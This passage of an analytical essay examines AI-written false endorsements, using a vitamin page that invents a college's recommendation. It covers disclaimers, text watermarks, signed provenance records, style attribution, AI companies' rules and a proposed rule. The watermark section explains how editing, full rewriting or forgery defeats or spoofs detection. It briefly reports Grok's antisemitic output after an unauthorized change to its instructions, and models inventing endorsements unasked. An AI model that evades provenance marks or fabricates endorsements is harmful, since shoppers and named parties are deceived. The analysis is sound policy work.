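Participants should also say whether they think AI wrote the page and whether they believe the advice, so that the three beliefs can be compared in the same people. They should also rate an accurate sentence, such as the one about the dose, because otherwise a notice that made people distrust the whole page would look like a success. A fourth version, with "This page was written with AI" in place of the disclaimer, would test whether disclosing AI authorship changes readers' beliefs about approval. A fifth could replace "recommends" with "in line with guidance from".

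The researchers would need to use a real college, with its consent, because its existing reputation is part of what they want to measure. They would also have to tell participants afterwards that the endorsement was false, and research on continued influence gives them reason to check a week later whether that correction had lasted.

### What the results mean for the four views

People who think using a name requires permission can accept any result from this experiment, since they object even when nobody is fooled. The existing research weakens the case for the compromise companies are most likely to offer them, which is to use the name without asking and add a disclaimer. It also shows that the problem isn't limited to celebrities, since a few hundred of anyone's messages are enough to train a passable imitation.

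The experiment matters most to people who object to misleading the audience, because a disclaimer that worked would answer their objection. Until someone runs it, it seems sensible to follow the 1987 court and make the company that relies on a notice show that it works. The *Question Time* results also give these people a reason to worry less about parody, because readers found answers less authentic when they didn't suit the speaker, and the statements in a good parody are usually very out of character for its target.

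The view that users are responsible relies partly on warnings like those in the *Walters* case. The experiments suggest that users less suspicious than Frederick Riehl could believe such a warning and still be influenced by the text. A manager who has never met the College's president can't tell an invented quotation from a real one by reading the draft carefully, so holding the manager responsible makes sense only if the duty is to contact the College.

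Nearly everyone who saw the AI label in Gallegos and colleagues' study believed it. That may be enough for people who think readers simply have a right to know. But there is almost no evidence that AI labels protect readers against false endorsements, and they can make readers doubt things that are true. Labels may also put honest companies at a disadvantage. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites studies in which people engaged less with labelled content, which gives a vitamin seller a reason to leave the label off.

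## Whether watermarks, signed records and style analysis can show who wrote or approved a text

Readers often can't tell an invented recommendation from a real one. Software can check a text for watermarks and signed provenance records, and style analysis can compare it with other writing by its supposed author. If the manager insists that the College recommended the capsules and the College denies it, the dispute is about whether the College approved the sentence, but these methods mostly provide evidence about who wrote it.

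### How a text watermark works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one partly at random. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" could continue with "overcast" or "grey", and it hardly matters which. A text watermark leaves a pattern across many small choices like this one.

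*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the best-known watermarking methods. At each position, a program combines a secret key with the previous word and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into favoured words and the rest. It then makes the favoured words somewhat more likely. This affects the model's choice when many words would fit, but has almost no effect when only one does, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Because the split depends on the previous word, the text doesn't noticeably lean towards any particular words.

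A detector with the key can rebuild the same lists from the text alone, without running the model. It counts the favoured words and computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

where T is the number of words it checks, g is the number of favoured words among them, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that the program favours at each position. Someone writing without the key would use about γT favoured words by luck, so the top of the fraction is the surplus over luck. The bottom is the standard deviation of that count.

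Suppose the vitamin draft has 200 words, each counted as one token, γ is 0.5, and the detector finds 130 favoured words. Chance alone would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07, so z = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which human writing should exceed only about three times in 100,000. The 200-token passages they generated with a small model contained 159.5 favoured tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. Most of those it missed were predictable text, including passages that the model had memorised from human writers.

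The low rate of false alarms depends on each word having an independent chance of being favoured. A sales page might repeat "vitamin D capsules" a dozen times, and if "capsules" is a favoured word after "D", every repetition would add to the score. Detectors can avoid this by counting each pair of words only once. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026), a study of seven text watermarks, points out that even then the guarantee assumes the lists for different preceding words are independent.

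### Short and edited text

"The College recommends a daily capsule for every adult" has nine words. If all nine were favoured words, z would be 4.5 / 1.5 = 3, which is below the threshold of 4. About one in 512 human-written sentences of that length would score as high by chance. With γ at 0.5, no text of fewer than 16 words can reach the threshold. The detector might find a watermark in the whole page, but it can't show that the model wrote this sentence.

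The most important words in an endorsement tend to carry the least of the watermark's pattern. When a manager asks the assistant to mention the College's approval, the model has little choice in how to name the College or the product.

Editing lowers the score quickly because each replaced word removes the pattern from its own position and from the next one, where the list of favoured words depended on the old word. If the manager replaces 50 scattered words in the 200-word draft, about half of the 100 affected words will still be favoured ones by chance. The other 100 keep their original rate of 65%, so the expected total falls from 130 to 115, and z falls to about 2.1.

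OpenAI's tests of its own watermark, textGrain, show a similar decline. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was much worse for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. When a quarter of the words were changed, the detection rate fell to 17%. OpenAI had set the detector to flag about 1% of unmarked text by mistake, so a newspaper checking 1,000 genuine statements could expect about ten false alarms.

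Watermarks are much harder to remove from longer texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a stricter version of the 2023 method, in which the model uses only favoured words. They calculated that if someone who knew the key changed 200 of 1,000 words in the most damaging way, the text would still have a z-score of 6.3. A complete rewrite, however, removes any watermark of this kind.

### SynthID-Text and who can check for it

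Google's watermark for text, SynthID-Text, chooses words through a tournament. The model draws several candidates according to its probabilities. A secret key and the preceding tokens, usually four, determine a random-looking score for each candidate. Candidates compete in pairs, the higher score wins, and the winners meet in further rounds with new scores until one is left. A detector with the key checks whether the words in a text have unusually high scores. Every candidate comes from the model's own draw, so the tournament never selects a word that the model could not have chosen without it.

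In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), Dathathri, See and colleagues presented a watermarking method as ready for use in commercial products. Their evaluation included about 20 million live Gemini responses and found no statistically significant drop in users' ratings, according to *Watermarking* (2026).

Google DeepMind (2024) announced in May of that year that it was adding the mark to text in the Gemini app and website. Anthropic now uses a version of it too. By December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that mark their text in every country where the company offers them. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings. OpenAI said in October that it would add textGrain to eligible ChatGPT text in the EU and let business customers elsewhere switch it on.

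Shoppers can't use most of these tools. Anthropic lets regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organizations apply to use its text detector, and OpenAI restricts its own to approved researchers and expert organizations. Google opened its SynthID Detector worldwide on 7 October 2026, but only for images and video (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). So if Gemini had produced the vitamin page, a shopper could check the picture of the president but not the quotation beside it.

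OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations", and the company worries that people will misread false alarms and misses. That is a reason to keep text detectors private, but the College would then need an approved organization's help to test a page that misuses its name.

### What a detected mark means

Each company has its own key, so a detected mark is evidence that a particular company's model handled the text, but not that the model composed it. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that press releases drafted by people could therefore carry the mark.

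The mark also contains nothing about the user, so it can't show which manager asked for the text. It could still be useful in a dispute, because a manager who swore that the president had dictated the quotation word for word would have to explain why it carried Claude's watermark.

A missing watermark doesn't show whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. A person may have written it, or it may come from a model that is older or doesn't add watermarks. The text may also be too short for a watermark to be detected, or someone may have edited it.

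Watermarks can also be forged. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that outsiders could copy several published text watermarks and produce text that a detector would wrongly attribute to the company whose mark they had copied. Someone could use this to make an AI company look responsible for a libel or a fake endorsement that its model never wrote. *Watermarking* proposes auditing detectors with separate limits for wrongly attributing a text to a system and wrongly ruling the system out. This makes sense because the two mistakes harm different people, but limits based on ordinary errors don't cover deliberate forgery.

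### Signed records under the C2PA standard

Provenance records rely on cryptographic signatures rather than statistics. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) calls its records Content Credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes each record as a set of statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The record also includes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if the file does. Software signs the record with a private key, and a certificate identifies the key's holder. Anyone with suitable software can then check who signed the record and whether it has changed since.

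The company that makes the tool usually signs the record. In October 2023, Leica began selling the first consumer camera that attaches signed records to its photos. Adobe has built signing into its editing programs, and Anthropic attaches a signed record to supported image files that Claude makes. The record on an AI-drawn copy of the College's crest would be evidence that an AI system made the image, but not that the College had allowed it.

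The signature doesn't ensure that the information in the record is accurate, because companies and people can sign false statements, although *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) describes it as providing that assurance. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, finds only one security guarantee in its specifications besides the detection of tampering with the record. Software can also detect changes to the file, except in parts that the signature doesn't cover. The critique stresses that the designers did not intend the standard to determine whether content is authentic. A camera that signs its pictures would produce a valid record for a photograph of a forged certificate from the College.

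A screenshot creates a new file without the signed record, and many platforms discard it when someone uploads a picture. The resulting file looks the same as one that never had a record. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that a missing record could be grounds for suspicion only if people attached records to everything, including genuine photographs.

One remedy is to combine watermarks with signed records. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes image watermarks that point to the full record, so that software can recover the record if a platform removes it. The report also warns that someone can paste the Content Credentials logo onto a picture that has no record, so a shopper who sees the logo still has to check the file.

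### How often platforms show the information

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested five large platforms in autumn 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest correctly labelled the highest share, 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others.

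In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

A missing label doesn't show that the platform deleted the record. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the C2PA effort, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. In other cases, platforms don't check for the format the record uses. Meta's image generator recorded the use of AI in a format from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. According to the IPTC, Instagram recognised some of these images as AI-made, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

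Checking a file directly was not much more reliable. In August 2026, when new laws began to require detection tools, Indicator and the human-rights organization WITNESS examined thirteen companies whose products generate images, video or audio. Seven appeared to have no public detector of their own. Of the other six, only one had a detector that identified all the test images from its own generator.

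All three tests used content from cooperative or at least well-known companies, and nobody tried to hide its origin. A fraudster could choose a generator that attaches no record, so these figures are probably close to the best the system could do in 2026. They may already be out of date, since platforms have been improving and face growing legal pressure.

### Naming an author from style

Style analysis needs no cooperation from the AI company or the platform. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used it to attribute the disputed *Federalist* papers to James Madison rather than Alexander Hamilton, partly because Hamilton used the word "upon" far more often.

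Software can represent the style of a passage as a list of numbers and compare it with that of another passage. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, tested this by giving software the start of a text and two continuations, one by the original author and one by a model. When GPT-4o had written the false continuation, the software picked the real one every time for podcast transcripts but only 55% of the time for academic prose, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

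Commercial detectors, which classify text as human or AI-made, now do much better than that on ordinary AI text. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested three of them in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. The detectors missed at most 1% of the passages that models wrote from a simple prompt. When models imitated a well-known writer from five samples, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages, and 24% to 29% in scientific writing. A false attribution to a named writer would use this kind of imitation. Two of the detectors flagged none of the 495 human passages, and the third wrongly flagged 4%.

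General-purpose models can go further and name the writer. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, December 2026) reports experiments, run mainly in October and November, in which models had to name the writer of a single text without web access, a list of candidates or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The conference had never made these reviews or the reviewers' identities public, so the model can't have memorised the answers. When given a list of reviewers to choose from, it correctly named the reviewer for 76% of a sample of 2,000 reviews.

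Its success depended heavily on how much of a person's writing it had probably seen. It identified 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year, but 2% of those by users who had not posted there. It identified every short story by authors with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads and 4% of those by authors with no profile. The researchers also asked it beforehand to rate its familiarity with each ICML reviewer. It then identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated most familiar and none of those by people it rated unfamiliar.

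The model's confidence scores were also a fairly good guide to whether its answers were right. Answers with at least 25% confidence were correct 87% of the time, and only 0.3% of all answers were both wrong and highly confident. This makes the method more useful as evidence than its average accuracy suggests, at least for famous writers and long texts. Accuracy was 14% for stories under 500 words.

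In the case of the vitamin page, a novelist with a large readership could use such a model to support a denial, but the little-known school nurse could not, because the model's training data probably includes nothing the nurse wrote. Several people may write and edit an institution's leaflets, so no one person's style represents the College. A nine-word recommendation also contains very little text for the model to analyse, whoever wrote it.

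A match can also be misleading, because a model that recognises a writer may be able to imitate that writer. Desai and colleagues gave another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, only Reddit usernames and forum names, and asked it to write two comments in each user's style. They then asked it who had written the comments. In 74 of the 166 cases where the model said it knew the user and had recognised them from real comments, it named that user as the author of at least one imitation. This shows that a model's verdict on style can't reliably separate a real text from a good copy. No human readers took part, so the study doesn't show that the imitations would fool the users' friends.

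The same study tested whether models could name the AI company behind a text. The best ones were right at least about 98% of the time for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but at most 35% of the time for eight other companies. They attributed to Anthropic's Claude at least 89% of the texts from Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Style analysis can therefore attribute a text to the wrong AI company even when nobody has forged anything.

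### Testing the methods against approval

Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would establish different things. The table shows what each would reveal if the recommendation were long enough to analyse, every assistant left an indelible watermark, software always recognised the president's style, and the College signed every endorsement it gave.

| How the recommendation came about | AI watermark | President's style | College's signature |
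|---|---|---|---|
| The president wrote it for this page, and the College approved it | No | Yes | Yes |
| An assistant drafted it, and the College approved it | Yes | No | Yes |
| An assistant invented it | Yes | No | No |
| A fraudster wrote it by hand | No | No | No |
| The president wrote it years ago about another product | No | Yes | No |

A watermark appears on one approved version and one invented version. The president's style appears on one approved version and on old words the manager reused without permission. Only the signature matches the College's approval in every row, because the College signs a text to approve it.

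The C2PA system can carry such signatures. A companion specification from the Creator Assertions Working Group lets a person or organization add a verified identity to a file's record. An organization can sign with its own certificate. An individual can use a service that checks an identity document or control of an online account and then vouches for the result. The signature covers the file's hash, so software can detect if someone moves it to a different file.

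Being named in a signed record doesn't by itself show endorsement. The president might sign a photograph as its creator without approving of the page where it appears. To show approval, the College would have to sign a statement that includes the exact words of the recommendation, the name of the product and preferably an expiry date. Otherwise the vitamin company could print a genuine signed sentence about vitamin D in general beside its own capsules. The signing certificate should also belong to the College, since the president's personal signature wouldn't show that the College had agreed.

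The College could list its endorsements on its own website, without special software, and the vitamin page could link to the entry. Anyone can see which organization's site they have reached, and the link would be less likely to be lost in copying than a record inside a file. But this only works if shoppers follow the link and read the entry.

Signatures can also fail. A thief who obtains the College's private key can sign anything in its name until the College cancels the certificate, and a careless employee can sign something the board never saw. But the College can control these risks, while it can't control the strength of an AI company's watermark.

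Shoppers can learn almost nothing from a missing signature, because few organizations sign their endorsements and many approve them by email. The College could change this for its own endorsements by announcing that it signs or lists every one. Shoppers would then have reason to doubt any claim of its support that was neither signed nor listed, even if the rest of the web never adopted a standard.

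## What AI companies' rules say and what a complete rule would need

Until organizations routinely sign or list their endorsements, shoppers mostly depend on what the assistant puts in the draft and what the manager does with it. AI companies publish a behaviour specification, which describes how the model should act, and a usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model. The manager may not have broken any rule for customers if the model adds the College's recommendation unasked, and no rule for the model can prevent the manager from typing the recommendation into a finished draft.

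Specifications are becoming standard among the large AI companies. Wikipedia's *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice, which asks companies to describe the principles a model should follow, how it ranks them, and which topics it should refuse. But a specification only describes how a company intends its models to behave, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models don't yet fully follow its specification. A change elsewhere in the system can also stop a good rule from working. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which made frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025 after an unauthorized change to its standing instructions.

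### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override root rules, and only OpenAI can set or change system rules. The operator's instructions rank next, then the user's, and finally guidelines, which context can override without an explicit instruction. For example, if a user asks the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate, it may swear without being told it can.

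Under OpenAI's rule against lying, the assistant should not, by default, mislead users, operators or third parties. Shoppers are third parties, so the rule covers the vitamin page. However, the rule has user-level authority, which means a user or an operator can override it with an explicit instruction. Hints aren't enough, because OpenAI wants any departure from truthfulness to be "transparent and legible". The departure is transparent to the person who gives the instruction, but not to shoppers, who never see that instruction.

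The rule against lying therefore still applies if the manager says "Write a persuasive sales page", but it may no longer prevent the false sentence if the manager says "Say the College recommends them", because that is an explicit instruction. Other rules might prevent it, since the assistant must refuse to help when a user reveals an illicit purpose. For instance, OpenAI says the assistant should not explain how to copy a doctor's signature, even to someone who just wants an insurance claim approved faster. But the manager has revealed no such purpose, and OpenAI tells the assistant to assume good intentions and never to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

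Some of the Model Spec's examples involve other kinds of false suggestion. In one, an operator runs a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want customers to know. When a customer asks whether GPT-4 powers it, Fred should reply that it isn't sure. The answer is false, but it hides a real connection with OpenAI rather than claiming a false one.

In another example, a user writing a satirical article asks for made-up government statistics, and the assistant writes that the Ministry of Finance reports that unemployment has fallen to 2.3%. OpenAI says this isn't lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. Its explanation doesn't mention the article's readers, who might reasonably expect the figure to be true.

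Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an assistant that speaks may use only the preset voice that the user or operator has selected. This is a system rule, so an operator can't have the assistant imitate a famous singer. The Model Spec has no equivalent rule for names.

The Model Spec's closest example to a false attribution concerns a company's motives. If a user asks why Acme wants to buy another firm, the assistant should describe what others have reported, suggest possible reasons, and add that neither company has confirmed them. Stating Acme's reasons as fact is a violation. OpenAI also guards against one kind of implied endorsement. When users press the assistant to take a side in a debate, it should remind them that its answer doesn't necessarily reflect its developer's views. The College would benefit from a similar rule, but the Model Spec has no section on implied endorsement or on impersonating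 real people and organizations.

All of this was in the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later revisions. The December 2025 revision mainly added principles for teenagers. The 18 August 2026 revision clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which could help when a manager wrongly believes that the College recommends the capsules. Neither announcement mentions a change to the rule against lying or a new rule on endorsements.

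### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. It has few fixed rules and mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. Its standard of honesty is higher than the Model Spec's. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it interacts with, which rules out white lies and false impressions created by technically true statements, such as "In line with guidance from the College".

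However, the standard applies only to sincere assertions, meaning claims Claude makes in its own voice. Persuasive writing for a user and role-play the user has set up don't count as lying. This exception is reasonable, since a student who asks for one side of a debate knows what kind of text to expect. But a sales page is also persuasive writing, and the shoppers who read it didn't ask for a one-sided text.

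Two other passages apply more closely to the vitamin page. Anthropic wants Claude to behave as a conscientious professional would, which includes not deceiving third parties on behalf of the people it works for. It also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does without instructions than for what it is asked to do. Together, these imply that Claude shouldn't claim the College's recommendation without being asked to.

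The companies' rules are less helpful when the manager asks for the claim of endorsement. Anthropic suggests that when Claude can't check a request, it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best overall. The best response to "Say the College recommends them" depends on how many of those senders have the College's approval, which nobody seems to have measured.

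Operators can give Claude another name and personality and tell it not to reveal which model a product uses. Claude may decline to say which model it is but shouldn't deny being Claude, and it should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Fred's "I'm not sure" would probably break these rules, because Claude would be pretending not to know. Both companies' rules on personas are mainly about whether users know they are talking to a machine and whose machine it is. They don't directly address a persona that uses a real person's name.

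Anthropic gives Claude further instructions in its own apps and publishes them in documents such as *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). In 2025, it instructed its Claude 4 models to avoid persuasive content that attributes invented quotations to real public figures. That instruction describes the problem with the quotation from the College's president well, but it leaves out organizations and people who aren't well known. It also didn't apply to products that other businesses built on Claude, such as a website that generates shop pages, because the operators of those products write the standing instructions.

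### Rules for customers

The usage policies deal with impersonation more directly, but each company defines it differently. OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibit using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about whether it is authentic. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) also prohibits editing pictures of real people without their explicit consent, and creating pictures to impersonate anyone.

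Anthropic's policy of September 2025 is the broadest. It prohibits impersonating real entities or creating fake personas, without consent or a legal right, to attribute content falsely or mislead people about its origin. An "entity" can be an organization, so this protects the College. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibits impersonating a living or dead individual without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive. Meta's policy for its Llama models prohibits impersonating another individual without consent, authorization or a legal right.

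These differences resemble those between the four views. Meta's clause applies when there is no permission, and Google's applies when there is deception, which disclosure can remedy. OpenAI's clause on likenesses applies only when there is both no consent and a risk of confusion, so it would probably allow a clearly labelled AI image of the College's president. The Google and Meta clauses protect individuals, so the College itself would have to rely on those companies' broader bans on fraud and deception.

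Contracts also place responsibility on customers. OpenAI's *Business terms* prohibit using its services in a way that violates anyone else's rights, which would include the president's right of publicity. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, people who build and share custom versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs, are "solely responsible" for the name, instructions and description they give a GPT, and for any output based on them. But this applies only "as between" the builder and OpenAI. It doesn't stop the College from suing OpenAI over a GPT called "Ask the College", or a court from deciding, as the Munich court did with Google, that the output was the company's own statement.

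### The endorsement nobody requested

None of these rules clearly covers a false endorsement that the model adds without being asked. The manager hasn't impersonated anyone or tried to deceive shoppers. OpenAI leaves many kinds of misuse to its usage policies because they depend on how people use content after the model generates it. That makes sense when a manager alters an accurate draft, but here the sentence was already false when the model wrote it.

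Some of the Model Spec's general rules should help. The assistant should make sure its factual claims are correct and leave out any inessential detail it is uncertain about. A sales page doesn't need the College's recommendation, so a model that followed the second rule perfectly would omit it. It might still write "in line with guidance from the College", which contains no obvious factual error.

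Other parts of the Model Spec could discourage an assistant from leaving a gap. OpenAI prefers text that the user can use immediately. One of its examples of a bad response is a generic Valentine's card that begins "My Dearest [Husband's Name]". The card is bad mainly because the assistant should have asked for personal details, but a model could learn from such examples to avoid brackets and fill in something plausible instead. If an operator's software inserts the output straight into a web page, the assistant also shouldn't ask questions or add comments, so it can't warn anyone about the claim.

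### A proposed rule

No AI company appears to have published a rule that covers all of this. The rule proposed below consists of five questions for the assistant to work through before it produces an output.

1. Does the output use a named party? A crest, a voice or a description that clearly identifies the party counts as well as a name.
2. What would the final audience take that party to have said, made or approved? The assistant should judge the finished output as its audience will encounter it, without the conversation that produced it.
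3. Does a source or the user's authority support that belief? A source must support the particular claim, and users have full authority only over their own names.
4. If the belief has no support, what should change? The assistant should drop a claim that nobody requested, correct one that has a true version, and leave a placeholder for one that the user wants and may be able to confirm. It should label words that are openly invented, if the audience might otherwise take them as real. If the user has made clear that a claim is false and that the audience is meant to believe it, the assistant should refuse that part and help with the rest.
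5. Who may override this? A named party may authorize the use of its own name. Users and operators may confirm that an approval exists, or set stricter rules, but may not tell the assistant to make people believe in an approval that doesn't exist. An operator that gives its product a living person's name or voice must also confirm that the person has agreed.

Most requests that mention a real person or organization would easily pass the second question. If someone asks for a summary of a senator's speech, the audience will correctly think that the senator gave the speech, so the assistant only has to summarize it accurately. A rule that treated every name as suspicious would make assistants tiresome, and people would find ways around it.

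The assistant often won't know who the final audience is, but it can usually infer this from the kind of text. People write sales pages for shoppers and press releases for journalists. If the purpose is unclear, the assistant should assume that readers may see the text without its notes.

A model can rely on memory to explain in conversation that most medical bodies support vaccination. But because models often invent references, a direct quotation or an endorsement in an advertisement needs to be based on a document that the model has retrieved or the user has supplied.

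The user's word is harder to assess. "The president approved this wording on Tuesday" is a statement of fact, and the assistant should normally accept it for a draft. "Say the College recommends them" is only an instruction, and the College may not have agreed. The assistant should leave a placeholder or ask whether the College has agreed. Asking would not conflict with OpenAI's ban on interrogating users about their intent, because the assistant would be requesting a fact needed for the page, just as it might ask the price of the capsules.

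The question's main purpose is to make an honest manager check. A dishonest one will say yes, but will then have stated a specific falsehood, which would make it hard to claim an honest mistake later.

The fourth question lists dropping the claim first because that is the easiest option and can't mislead anyone. The experiments described earlier give little reason to think that a notice will undo a false endorsement, so the proposal uses labels only for fiction, role-play and imitation, where the label doesn't have to contradict the text. Placeholders work only when a person will read the draft. If the output goes straight onto a website, shoppers could see "[add approved quotation here]", so the assistant should leave the claim out.

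OpenAI would have to place the limits on overriding from the last question at system level or higher, because operators and users can explicitly override anything lower. The company prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the lowest level, so that people keep control over the assistant. But it has already made an exception for voices, and a false statement in the College's name can do as much harm as an imitation of its president's voice. Also, under the proposal, the assistant would check whether the named party said or approved what the audience will believe it did, not judge whether the user's aims are good.

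The rule would sometimes block legitimate work. For example, it would stop an assistant from writing the false endorsement for the vitamin-page experiment described earlier, even if the College consented. An AI company could allow such research under a separate agreement. Otherwise, the researchers would have to write the nine-word endorsement themselves.

### The rule on the vitamin page

When the manager asks only for a persuasive page, the assistant leaves out any recommendation from the College, because nobody has supplied one. It doesn't need to explain the omission, because the manager never asked for a recommendation.

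Suppose the College's leaflet on healthy eating lists oily fish as a source of vitamin D. The assistant could say so in an answer to a question about diet. On the sales page, especially beside a crest, shoppers would probably take the same sentence as support for the capsules. The assistant can keep the fact about fish and drop the College's name. This is stricter than ordinary fact-checking, but here the name would mainly suggest an approval that the leaflet doesn't contain.

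If the manager then writes "Say the College recommends them, and add a quote from its president", the assistant should write the page with marked spaces for the recommendation and the quote, and mention that the College needs to supply or approve the wording. It could also offer to draft an email asking the College to do so. If the manager replies that the president has approved a particular sentence, the assistant should include it. If the manager replies that the College said no but shoppers won't check, the assistant should refuse to write the endorsement but still finish the rest of the page.

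A licence for the crest is a harder case because the College has agreed to the use. Under the proposal, the licence must also justify what shoppers will believe. The assistant should therefore describe the arrangement accurately, for example by writing "The company pays the College to display its crest," though the manager may well prefer to leave the crest off.

A request from the website's operator to put a line claiming professional approval on every health page doesn't confirm that any approval exists, so the assistant should leave the line out. An operator with real endorsements could list them, with the exact wording and the products they cover, and the assistant could then use them without asking each manager.

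### Eight other cases

Suppose a press officer asks an AI assistant to write a quotation from the company's chief executive. Journalists will take it as the chief executive's own words, and press officers usually have the authority to draft it but not to approve it. The assistant should write the quotation and label it "draft for approval". It shouldn't invent facts, such as a claim to have met 200 customers, because a busy executive may approve the text without noticing them.

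A letter for the user's own signature needs no label or placeholder. A line such as "my doctor has advised me not to travel" attributes advice to someone else, so the assistant should include it only if the user has mentioned that advice. The assistant can draft a letter for the doctor to review and sign, but it shouldn't reproduce the doctor's signature.

Whether satire misleads depends on what readers will believe. The Ministry of Finance example in the Model Spec is weak because unemployment of 2.3% is believable and someone could easily quote the sentence without the rest of the article. An impossible figure such as minus 4% would be safer and probably funnier. If the user wants a deadpan article with realistic figures, the assistant should put the word "satire" in the headline or standfirst, which is less likely to spoil the joke than an explanatory note.

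A request for an essay in a columnist's style usually passes the first question, since the columnist's name won't appear in the essay. The assistant should avoid copying the columnist's sentences, but it doesn't need to add a notice. If the user asks for the columnist's byline, the assistant should leave it out unless the columnist has agreed to it, because it would falsely attribute the essay to the columnist.

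A pupil who questions a simulated Galileo knows that a machine is answering, so a short notice at the start is enough, and the assistant can then stay in character. The risk arises when the pupil wants a quotation for an essay. The assistant should then step out of the role and distinguish Galileo's recorded words from the ones it made up.

The proposed rule would do little for the families of people who died recently, because it requires consent only from living people whose names or voices operators use for their products. SiliconANGLE's *Open AI to crack down on deepfakes after backlash in Hollywood* (2025) reports that OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. made with its video generator, Sora 2. Zelda Williams had called videos of her late father, the actor Robin Williams, "disgusting". Her objection would stand even if every viewer knew that the videos were fake. A company could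 reasonably add a separate rule that lets families object.

Testimonials need particular care because a small edit can change what a customer seems to have experienced. If a customer wrote "I think I feel a bit less tired", the assistant may shorten this but may not turn it into "I have so much more energy". If the manager asks for five glowing reviews and supplies none, the assistant should leave spaces for real ones. Invented customers aren't named parties, so the proposal doesn't cover them, but ordinary rules on honesty should. The FTC has also banned fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, since October 2024.

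An operator may give a branded persona any invented name, such as "Fred". A shop can also have its assistant speak on its behalf, because the shop is the named party. To offer "Julia Angwin" as an editor, the operator of a writing tool would have to confirm that she had agreed, and the persona would still have to tell anyone who sincerely asked that she wasn't writing the comments. The assistant usually can't check the operator's confirmation, but the AI company can ask to see the contract when it reviews the product.

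The manager's agent is emailing fifty pharmacies and has drafted a sentence saying that the College's president suggested getting in touch. It has no source for this, so it should drop the sentence. If the manager had asked for the sentence, the agent should pause and ask the manager to confirm it once for all fifty emails. The agent should have stronger evidence than it would need for a draft, because nobody will review the emails before they go out. OpenAI already treats sending email as a side effect that the assistant should control, and prohibits agents from deceiving people "unless explicitly authorized". The proposal would remove that exception for false claims about a named party's approval.

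### Where the four views would decide differently

Each column in this table applies one view alone, without the compromises in the proposal.

| Case | A name needs permission | Audiences may not be misled | The user is responsible | Outputs disclose their origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's draft quotation | Write it if the chief executive allows such drafts | Write it, but don't publish it until the chief executive approves | Write it | Write it and mark it as AI-drafted |
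| Letter for the user's signature | Write it | Write it if its claims are true | Write it | Write it and mark it as AI-drafted |
| Satire | Write it, as comment on public affairs | Write it if readers will see the joke | Write it | Write it with a notice |
| Style imitation | Write it if no name appears | Write it | Write it | Write it with a notice |
| Historical role-play | Ask the family if the death was recent | Play the role if the audience knows it is invented | Play the role | Play the role with a notice |
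| Testimonial | Use it only if the customer consents | Use it only if it reflects what the customer said | Write what the user requests | Write it and mark it as AI-drafted |
| Branded persona | Require a licence for a real person's name | Allow it if users know that the person isn't involved | Let the operator decide | Allow it if the persona says that it is an AI |
| Agent's email | Leave out the president's name | Leave out the false suggestion | Send it, and the manager answers for it | Send it with a notice that an AI wrote it |

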